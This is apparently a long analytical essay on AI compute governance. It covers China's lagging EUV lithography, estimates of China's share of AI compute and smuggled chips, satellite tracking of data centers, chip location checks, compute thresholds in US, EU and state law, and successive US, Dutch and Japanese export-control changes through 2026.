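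China is much further behind on EUV. Reuters reported in late 2025 that a secretive state project had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made working chips. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and the secondhand market, and people on the project said former ASML employees were essential. According to Tom's Hardware, the government wanted chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

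In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put it three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines have sources of 250 watts or more. A weaker source has to shine on each wafer for longer, so an exposure at 15 watts would take about 17 times as long as at 250 watts. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Korean specialists who suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

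The AI Futures Project puts commercial 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines at 2037 to 2039, based on a comparison of the Reuters prototype with the demonstration machines ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. UBS also considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within a decade. Khan predicted that China would have no competitive lithography industry by the end of 2029 and no commercial EUV machine by the start of 2031. Both predictions therefore look likely to come true. But ASML's history is a single case, and its engineers didn't have 2026's AI systems to write software and run simulations. The AI Futures Project considers AI a large source of uncertainty and did not include it in its dates.

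### Five percent or fifteen

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ by a factor of three:

| What the estimate counts | Period | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers | 2025 | 15% |
| Computing power of AI chips that ended up in each country, including chips China made | Since 2022 | About 10% |
| Computing power of leading AI chips that Chinese companies own | End of 2025 | Just over 5% |

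The first figure, an American share of about 75 percent, comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and depends on which clusters the researchers could find. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used similar data from Epoch AI, treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The 15 percent figure could still be too high as a share of the world's AI computing power if the survey missed more capacity elsewhere than in China.

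The second figure, from Epoch AI's work on customs records and Chinese production, covers where chips went. The third covers who owns them, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* adds that the Chinese share had fallen over time. Neither method would count chips that a Chinese company rents in another country as Chinese.

Smuggling widens the range. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about 3 percent of the world's stock. If the 5 percent figure leaves out all smuggled chips, adding the median gives about 8 percent. At the top of Epoch AI's range, most of China's AI computing power would come from smuggled chips.

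All these estimates also depend on the unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that people usually calculate H100-equivalents from a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. That ignores memory and software, where Chinese chips are weakest, so China's share of useful computing is probably somewhat smaller than its share on paper. Comparing single sites avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

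### Slowed or spurred?

Supporters of the controls say the restrictions set China back by years and would have done more if governments had applied them sooner and more strictly. SMIC's best process is still in the 7 nm class, which TSMC first mass-produced in 2018. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts China three to five years behind TSMC in making processors and attributes much of the difficulty to a lack of lithography machines. Huawei's dependence on foreign memory and dies from TSMC is also good evidence that it could not get enough at home.

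The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even if it made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later counted about 800,000 Huawei chips made that year. The optimists about Chinese production were right about the number of chips, but Nvidia grew so fast that Huawei still had a tiny share in 2026.

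The same camp has evidence that the rules had gaps. The Dutch restrictions on immersion machines took effect only in September 2023, almost a year after the American rule, and some Chinese fabs can still buy an ASML model capable of making 7 nm chips. CSIS found that the three largest American equipment makers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. In 2024 ASML's chief executive said Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" all the machines they had bought, so many of the machines were probably waiting to be installed. Stockpiling let SMIC keep expanding after the rules changed. CSIS concludes that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

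Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they had been unable to win. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Estimates of its later share vary. Park's *The Great Decoupling* puts it at 39 percent in 2024 and cites a Bernstein projection of 8 percent for 2026, with Huawei at about half the market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* gives a much higher figure than Park. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projects that Chinese chips will take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market in 2026. SMIC reported record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, 91 percent of it from China, and industry observers in Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026) called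 the switch to domestic chips irreversible.

Chinese equipment makers have gained customers in the same way. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to run a Chinese lithography machine in its fab. By 2025 SMIC was testing one, and Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines were selling far more than before.

These figures measure who sells chips in China, not how many chips China has. Chinese firms can take 90 percent of a market that is still short of chips, so the critics may be right that the controls protect Chinese chipmakers, and the supporters may be right that China has a shortage. The controls also don't explain all of the protection. Washington decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but in August 2026 TrendForce still thought successful shipments highly uncertain, and the Chinese government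 was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. IFP, a Washington think tank that favors restrictions, had argued that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sold. The critics can answer that Beijing learned to do this because of the controls.

The history supports parts of both accounts. Research spending at the large Chinese equipment makers grew very quickly before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without pressure from American controls. Yet in 2019, when no significant controls applied to YMTC, more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers were working full time to replace American parts. YMTC was reacting to what had happened to ZTE. CSIS takes this as strong evidence that the controls made Chinese firms want local suppliers more, but points out that this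 demand doesn't mean Chinese firms can build good machines.

Nobody can know how China's chip industry would have developed without the export controls. With EUV machines, SMIC might have reached 5 nm or better years ago, or its customers might have kept buying from TSMC and left it little reason to try. Huawei might have stayed a minor supplier of AI chips, or Beijing might have forced companies to buy from it anyway. Any estimate of how much the controls held China back or spurred its own chipmaking is therefore a guess, though the shortage is easier to attribute to them because Huawei went to great trouble to get around them. Any spur would show up later, mostly in lithography. If SMIC makes 7 nm chips in volume on Aishengna's machines by 2030, several years ahead of the AI Futures Project's dates, critics will have a much stronger case that the controls sped up China's progress, although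 Beijing's 2015 roadmap could also explain it.

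## Did chips and training runs prove countable and traceable?

The strategists also assumed that outsiders could see and count compute. By late 2026, researchers with no official access could find many of the largest data centers and estimate their power fairly well. They knew much less about where chips went after the first sale and could only guess at the size of most leading training runs.

### The footprint of 10²⁶ operations

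California regulates models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer gets 35 percent of that speed and trains for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it needs:

10²⁶ operations ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) ≈ 37,000 chips

Each chip and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, or 46 megawatts for the whole cluster. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, then another 20 to 40 percent for cooling and electrical losses. The computing equipment would therefore draw a little over 50 megawatts, and the whole site 63 to 74. GPT-3's training run probably drew about 2 megawatts.

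The developer could halve these figures by training for 180 days. It could also use 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast and which Epoch AI believes most frontier developers now use. An equivalent cluster of Huawei chips would be easier to spot because it would need more power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia needs 170 megawatts to run the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. At that rate, matching those 37,000 H100s would take nearly 80 megawatts.

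Epoch AI warns that it can easily miss sites below 100 megawatts, so an outsider might well overlook a data center built for a single run of 10²⁶ operations. Inside the largest data centers, a run of that size no longer stands out. SpaceX's Colossus 2 must have the equivalent of more than a million H100s, since Horinger has 7 percent of its capacity. At 35 percent of peak speed, Colossus 2 would perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

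### What shows from above

Analysts can usually identify an AI data center by its cooling equipment, because the chips produce so much heat that the fans have to stand on the roof or around the building. They also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. Epoch AI uses the type, number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power its computers use. It then estimates the number of chips from what the owner is known to have bought.

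Estimating cooling capacity from cooling equipment worked well for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Its seven cooling towers, with two fans each, implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and the water flow in a permit document implied nearly the same. The method failed on a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where the analysts mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time.

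Permits and company documents fill some of the gaps. Local authorities in the United States often publish air pollution permit applications for backup generators, which list the number of generators and their capacity. Epoch AI had six sources on the power of OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Images can also show that a company has exceeded a limit or overstated its progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where xAI was allowed 15 temporary gas turbines. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. In the United Arab Emirates, the builder Khazna announced in April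 2025 that the steel structure of its Ajman data center was complete, but images suggest it was only nearing completion in August.

These cases show that outsiders can check construction, but checking what happens inside a finished building is much harder. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, both supporters of compute governance, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Analysts often can't tell which AI company is renting a site, because the contracts are secret.

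By December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent. The gap is partly deliberate, because Epoch focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, where permits are easy to find. A government with its own satellites and the power to demand electricity records could cover more of the capacity at home, but it would have to rely mostly on satellite images to track sites in a rival state that publishes no permits.

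### Missing chips

Nvidia knows how many chips it sells and who buys them first, but where the chips go next is less certain. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear whether the other 50,000 went to China.

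Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 combines two estimates of that total. One starts with chips that went missing from legitimate buyers and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales and gives about 700,000.

Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, almost nine-tenths of them from two cases, Megaspeed and one involving servers made by the American company Super Micro. To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is ever discovered. Its median guess was a quarter, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range ran from a tenth to four-fifths. This guess is a large source of uncertainty in the final estimate.

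Other estimates are similar, but they add little independent support. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and part of Epoch AI's model both started from CNAS's estimate for 2024. CNAS (2025) had searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

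Trade records give a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the number of diverted chips.

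In March 2026 the US government charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers for the scheme, and that at least $510 million of them reached China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At the average value in Epoch AI's data, $510 million of servers would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under four months.

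One of the three, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. In a separate case, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million in servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

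On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

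Senators repeatedly asked Jensen Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he gave no number. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 controls in the White House, called this the most important thing to find out. He noted that Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

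Smuggling hardly affects estimates of the world's AI compute, since even the high estimate of 1.6 million smuggled chips is only about 7 percent of the total. But it makes a large difference to estimates of China's compute, and the strategists most wanted to count a rival's chips. The median estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for about 18 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

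### Asking a chip where it is

The Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants deceived both the manufacturer's auditors and a government inspector. That is a good reason to want chips with a built-in way to verify their identity and location.

The simplest location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometers, the distance light travels in half that time. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. Slow networks only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a quick reply proves that the chip is not in China, but a slow reply doesn't show where it is.

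The location check works only if nobody can copy the key. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticizes the main bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, for not specifying how anyone would verify a chip's location if somebody broke into its secure area. A location check also doesn't show what a chip is computing, or for whom. A Chinese company can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude such rentals. The US government generally allowed these rentals until November 16, 2026, when it prohibited China from renting large quantities of chips that China could not buy.

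Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Brundage and colleagues asked chip companies in 2020 to put secure enclaves into AI chips, and Nvidia has done so since the H100. Nvidia has also released Fleet Intelligence, software originally meant to help data center operators monitor the health and inventory of their chips. In late November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The US government could then audit the records. No chipmaker is known to sell a chip that keeps the kind of training log Shavit's scheme would need.

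Under the Chip Security Act, companies could meet the tracking requirement through inspections, attestations or location signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, later recalled that Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defense act, which Congress had not yet passed.

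China was early to object, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, because American experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. The security expert Schneier drew attention to the accusation, which Nvidia denies, in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites software experts who think a location check need not make a chip less secure.

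They are probably right about a check that only times a reply. The objection is more serious for software that reports on a customer's machines, and much more serious for a remote off switch, which an attacker could also use. The bill postpones stronger measures, such as slowing a chip down, until the government has studied them. CSIS also worries that foreign customers may buy elsewhere if they suspect, rightly or not, that Washington controls their chips.

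Location checks would also do little about the chips already in China, because an owner who has smuggled a chip has no reason to let it reply. The seller could at least take a chip's silence as a sign that something may be wrong, but someone would then have to investigate, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau that enforces the controls as extremely short of resources.

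### Thresholds become law

A location check would not show a regulator what anyone had trained. Governments have relied mostly on compute thresholds for that, as Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues had urged Britain to do.

| Rule | Operations | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
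| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The European Commission can add models below the line | Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The executive order required developers to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It also required companies to report any data center cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster that size would need 100,000 H100s, and its computers would use about 140 megawatts, enough that outsiders might have been able to check whether companies had reported their clusters. The EU law presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a "systemic risk" and requires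 the developer to assess and reduce that risk. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours.

In 2023, the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations was higher than any known model had reached, while the EU's was low enough to include GPT-4. Training runs have since grown enough for current models to exceed the American threshold. Grok 4 took about five times that many operations.

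These laws depend on what developers report because public evidence about training runs has worsened. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez could estimate training compute mostly from published papers, and OpenAI still gave a figure for GPT-3 in 2020. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety, and most leading American developers now publish no such figures. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4's training compute was between half and twice the American threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the model exceeds it. They know less about training runs than they did in 2018, although they can find data centers more easily.

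### A poor measure of risk, or a good first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators who pick a number overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model of that size will do. Developers were also finding ways to improve models while adding little to the compute counted, such as training on another model's outputs or giving a model tools and more time to answer. If governments kept thresholds, she wanted them to change with the field and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

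Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI defended a narrower use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They considered it the best available way to identify models that need closer scrutiny, because it correlates with ability, developers can estimate it cheaply before training starts, and outsiders can in principle verify it. They agreed that compute should not determine which safeguards a model needs, and argued that regulators should use the threshold to decide whom to question, then rely on tests of the model itself.

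Both sides would therefore reject a rule that treats 10²⁶ operations as dangerous in itself, but they disagree about how much a compute filter misses. Heim and Koessler's position looks strong for frontier models, since nobody has built the most capable model of the day with little compute. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer only has to do some paperwork. Hooker's position looks strong for the models that follow, such as DeepSeek's V3, which overtook a leading American model within six months and used only a third of the compute in the EU's threshold.

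Reasoning models support Hooker's case more than Heim and Koessler's. Pretraining compute would not have distinguished OpenAI's o3 from the much weaker GPT-4o. California's law partly fixes this by counting the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, but no count of training operations includes the computing a customer pays for when a model reasons for longer. Still, a threshold would have led a regulator to watch the companies that first built reasoning models anyway.

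Distillation does more damage, because the copier's training run doesn't include the one that produced the original model. The EU law tries to count the computing that goes into making artificial training data, but this barely changes the total. Writing a trillion tokens with a model like V3, which uses 37 billion parameters and two operations per parameter for each token, takes:

2 × 37 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²² operations

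That is about 2 percent of what V3 took to train. New York's legislature tried another approach in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. This required the regulator to know where a model's training data came from, which is harder to establish than how many chips a developer has.

The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of larger models. That answers much of Hooker's objection, but someone has to test the smaller models first, and regulators were supposed to use the threshold to decide which models to test.

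## Did governments use compute for the purposes the strategists had in mind?

The early papers explained why governments could control compute, but said much less about what governments would do with that power. Khan and his colleagues at CSET expected Washington to apply its controls consistently and coordinate them with allies. The safety researchers hoped governments would put some of the effort into making AI development safer. Of these, only coordination with allies has come close to happening.

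### Eight changes in three years

After the October 2022 rule, the US government changed its policy on AI chips at least eight more times by December 2026:

| Date | Change | Direction | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wider limits on chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter | Closing loopholes in the 2022 rule |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Tighter | Limiting China's ability to make advanced chips |
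| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing under the "diffusion rule" | Tighter | Keeping powerful AI from malicious users |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | End of the diffusion rule | Looser | Burden on companies and offense to allies |
| July 2025 | Return of the H20 | Looser | Keeping China dependent on American technology |
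| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for Nvidia's H200 | Looser | Jobs, revenue and the American chip industry |
| November 2026 | Licenses for renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter | Stopping evasion through foreign data centers |

Every change under President Biden tightened the controls. President Trump has tightened them twice and loosened them three times.

The October 2023 update was a response to the A800, a chip Nvidia had made for China by slowing the links between chips. Officials dropped the condition on links, so a speed score of 4,800 alone was now enough to require a license. They also limited speed per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small chips, and extended the license requirement to more than 40 additional countries through which chips might reach China. The government wanted to stop China from buying or making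 chips "critical for military advantage", according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said, "No way are we going to let them catch up" (quoted by Allen and Goldston). The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers.

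Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its speed score of 2,368 was half the limit and about a seventh of the H100's. But it could read from memory faster than the H100, and the rule did not limit memory speed. Fast memory became much more valuable once reasoning models made inference a larger part of AI computing.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of HBM to China and added 140 companies to the Entity List. It also claimed authority over foreign chipmaking machines that contain any chip made with American tools. Allen and Goldston point out that effectively every chip on earth is made with them. HBM was a well-chosen target, since a shortage of it limits Huawei's output more than anything else in 2026. But Huawei had already stockpiled some, and the Bureau did not list CXMT, the Chinese company most likely to end the shortage.

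### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued its last and most ambitious rule a week before leaving office. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy AI chips freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Most other countries could import about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, and their companies could qualify for more by meeting security standards. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

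This rule came closest of all the American export rules to what safety researchers had wanted. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes one of its aims as giving buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations" access to the best models and large clusters. But these conditions were mostly meant to prevent theft and diversion, not accidents.

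Several governments protested the AI Diffusion Rule's ceilings on chip imports, which applied to countries including Poland, Switzerland and Israel. Microsoft warned that countries with a ceiling would turn to China for their chips. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

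The withdrawal left it unclear which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) describes the suspicion that Chinese companies had since used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to acquire Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without a license. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the bureau did not state until May 31, 2026 that a 2023 license requirement had applied to such sales all along.

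### From the H20 to the H200

The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and let them resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump in person. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Security experts, including officials from Trump's first administration, called the decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter quoted in *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025). In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

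Like Lutnick, Khan had wanted China to keep buying foreign chips. But while Lutnick was mainly talking about market share, Khan wanted governments to use that dependence to count the chips and refuse sales to particular buyers, and to withhold the machines China needed to make its own chips.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200's speed score is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. The new rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and read less than 6,500 gigabytes a second from memory. Exporters have to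 certify that:

- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer,
- Chinese buyers will get at most half as many of the chips as American customers have received,
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely,
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment.

Chips from Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States for testing. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that they would then presumably owe a 25 percent import tariff, which took effect the same day as the rule. The bureau kept its presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company could now get an H200 more easily in Shanghai than through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

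The January 2026 rule resembles CSET's 2021 advice more than the 2022 rule did. Exporters also have to list remote users connected to China and several other countries, so each license gives the government information that a flat refusal would not. The stated reasons were again commercial. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump on jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, on strengthening "the American technology ecosystem". Critics objected that the sales would relieve the shortage that the controls had created. The objection is strong because Huawei's best chip does only about half as much arithmetic as an H100. Senate Democrats were still pressing Trump about chip controls when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

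### Renting, and the response in Congress

The November 2026 rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips they can't buy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers need a license if they know that a data center will provide companies based in China, or in another country under an arms embargo, with chips whose speed scores total more than 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 35 percent of peak speed, that many H100s could repeat GPT-3's training run in about 14 days but would need roughly 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover anyone planning a large training run, as well as some much smaller customers.

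Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems. The same rule restores a small part of the diffusion rule's worldwide licensing system by requiring licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. Exporters have to report these exempt sales every month, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

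Officials released the rule just before Trump's next talks with Xi (Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026)). Unusually, the bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. By November 18, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though the US government still allowed the sales (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

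Members of Congress from both parties want to make the controls harder for a president to loosen. In July, Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and two related bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

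In 2025 Nvidia helped defeat a similar measure, with White House support. It now says it will support limits set by Congress, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026). The former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt opposed adding the chip bills to the NDAA because he thought they would harm the American AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

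### The Dutch and the Japanese

Khan thought that controls on chipmaking machines needed only three governments, and all three acted. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Dutch restrictions on immersion lithography followed that September. Neither government named China in its rules. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave three reasons, none of them AI safety: keeping Dutch machines out of foreign weapons programs, avoiding long-term dependence on others and preserving the country's technological lead.

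Allen and Goldston find that allied governments generally have the legal power to control more exports than they do, though many have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. They consider willingness and enforcement at least as important as legal power. Washington has therefore combined persuasion with threats. The December 2024 update exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its new claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made machines because they had controls of their own, but it did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan.

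Dutch industry also remains closely tied to China despite allied cooperation. According to CSET's studies, China provided 15 percent of ASML's revenue, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. Faisal reports that the MATCH Act, one of the three bills in Congress, would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but after negotiations it would require them to get American permission. The three governments acted together much as Khan had hoped, but six years after his first paper they still had not agreed on which machines to restrict.

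### Beijing's own chokepoint

China responded with export controls on minerals. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rule, it announced license requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On December 3, 2024, the day after the American update, it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, in reply to Trump's tariffs, it required licenses for seven rare earths, and some carmakers halted production because they could not get rare-earth magnets.

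That October, China imposed far broader controls, which covered foreign products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American rule covers foreign chips made with American tools. After Trump met Xi at the end of the month, China suspended the October controls for a year. In return, Washington suspended a new rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed companies. Lutnick had already described the resumption of H20 sales as part of a deal on rare-earth magnets.

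Khan had concluded from China's 2010 rare-earth restrictions that Chinese retaliation would be bearable. When China retaliated in 2025, the United States coped only by giving up some of its own controls, because other countries still could not refine rare earths in large quantities.

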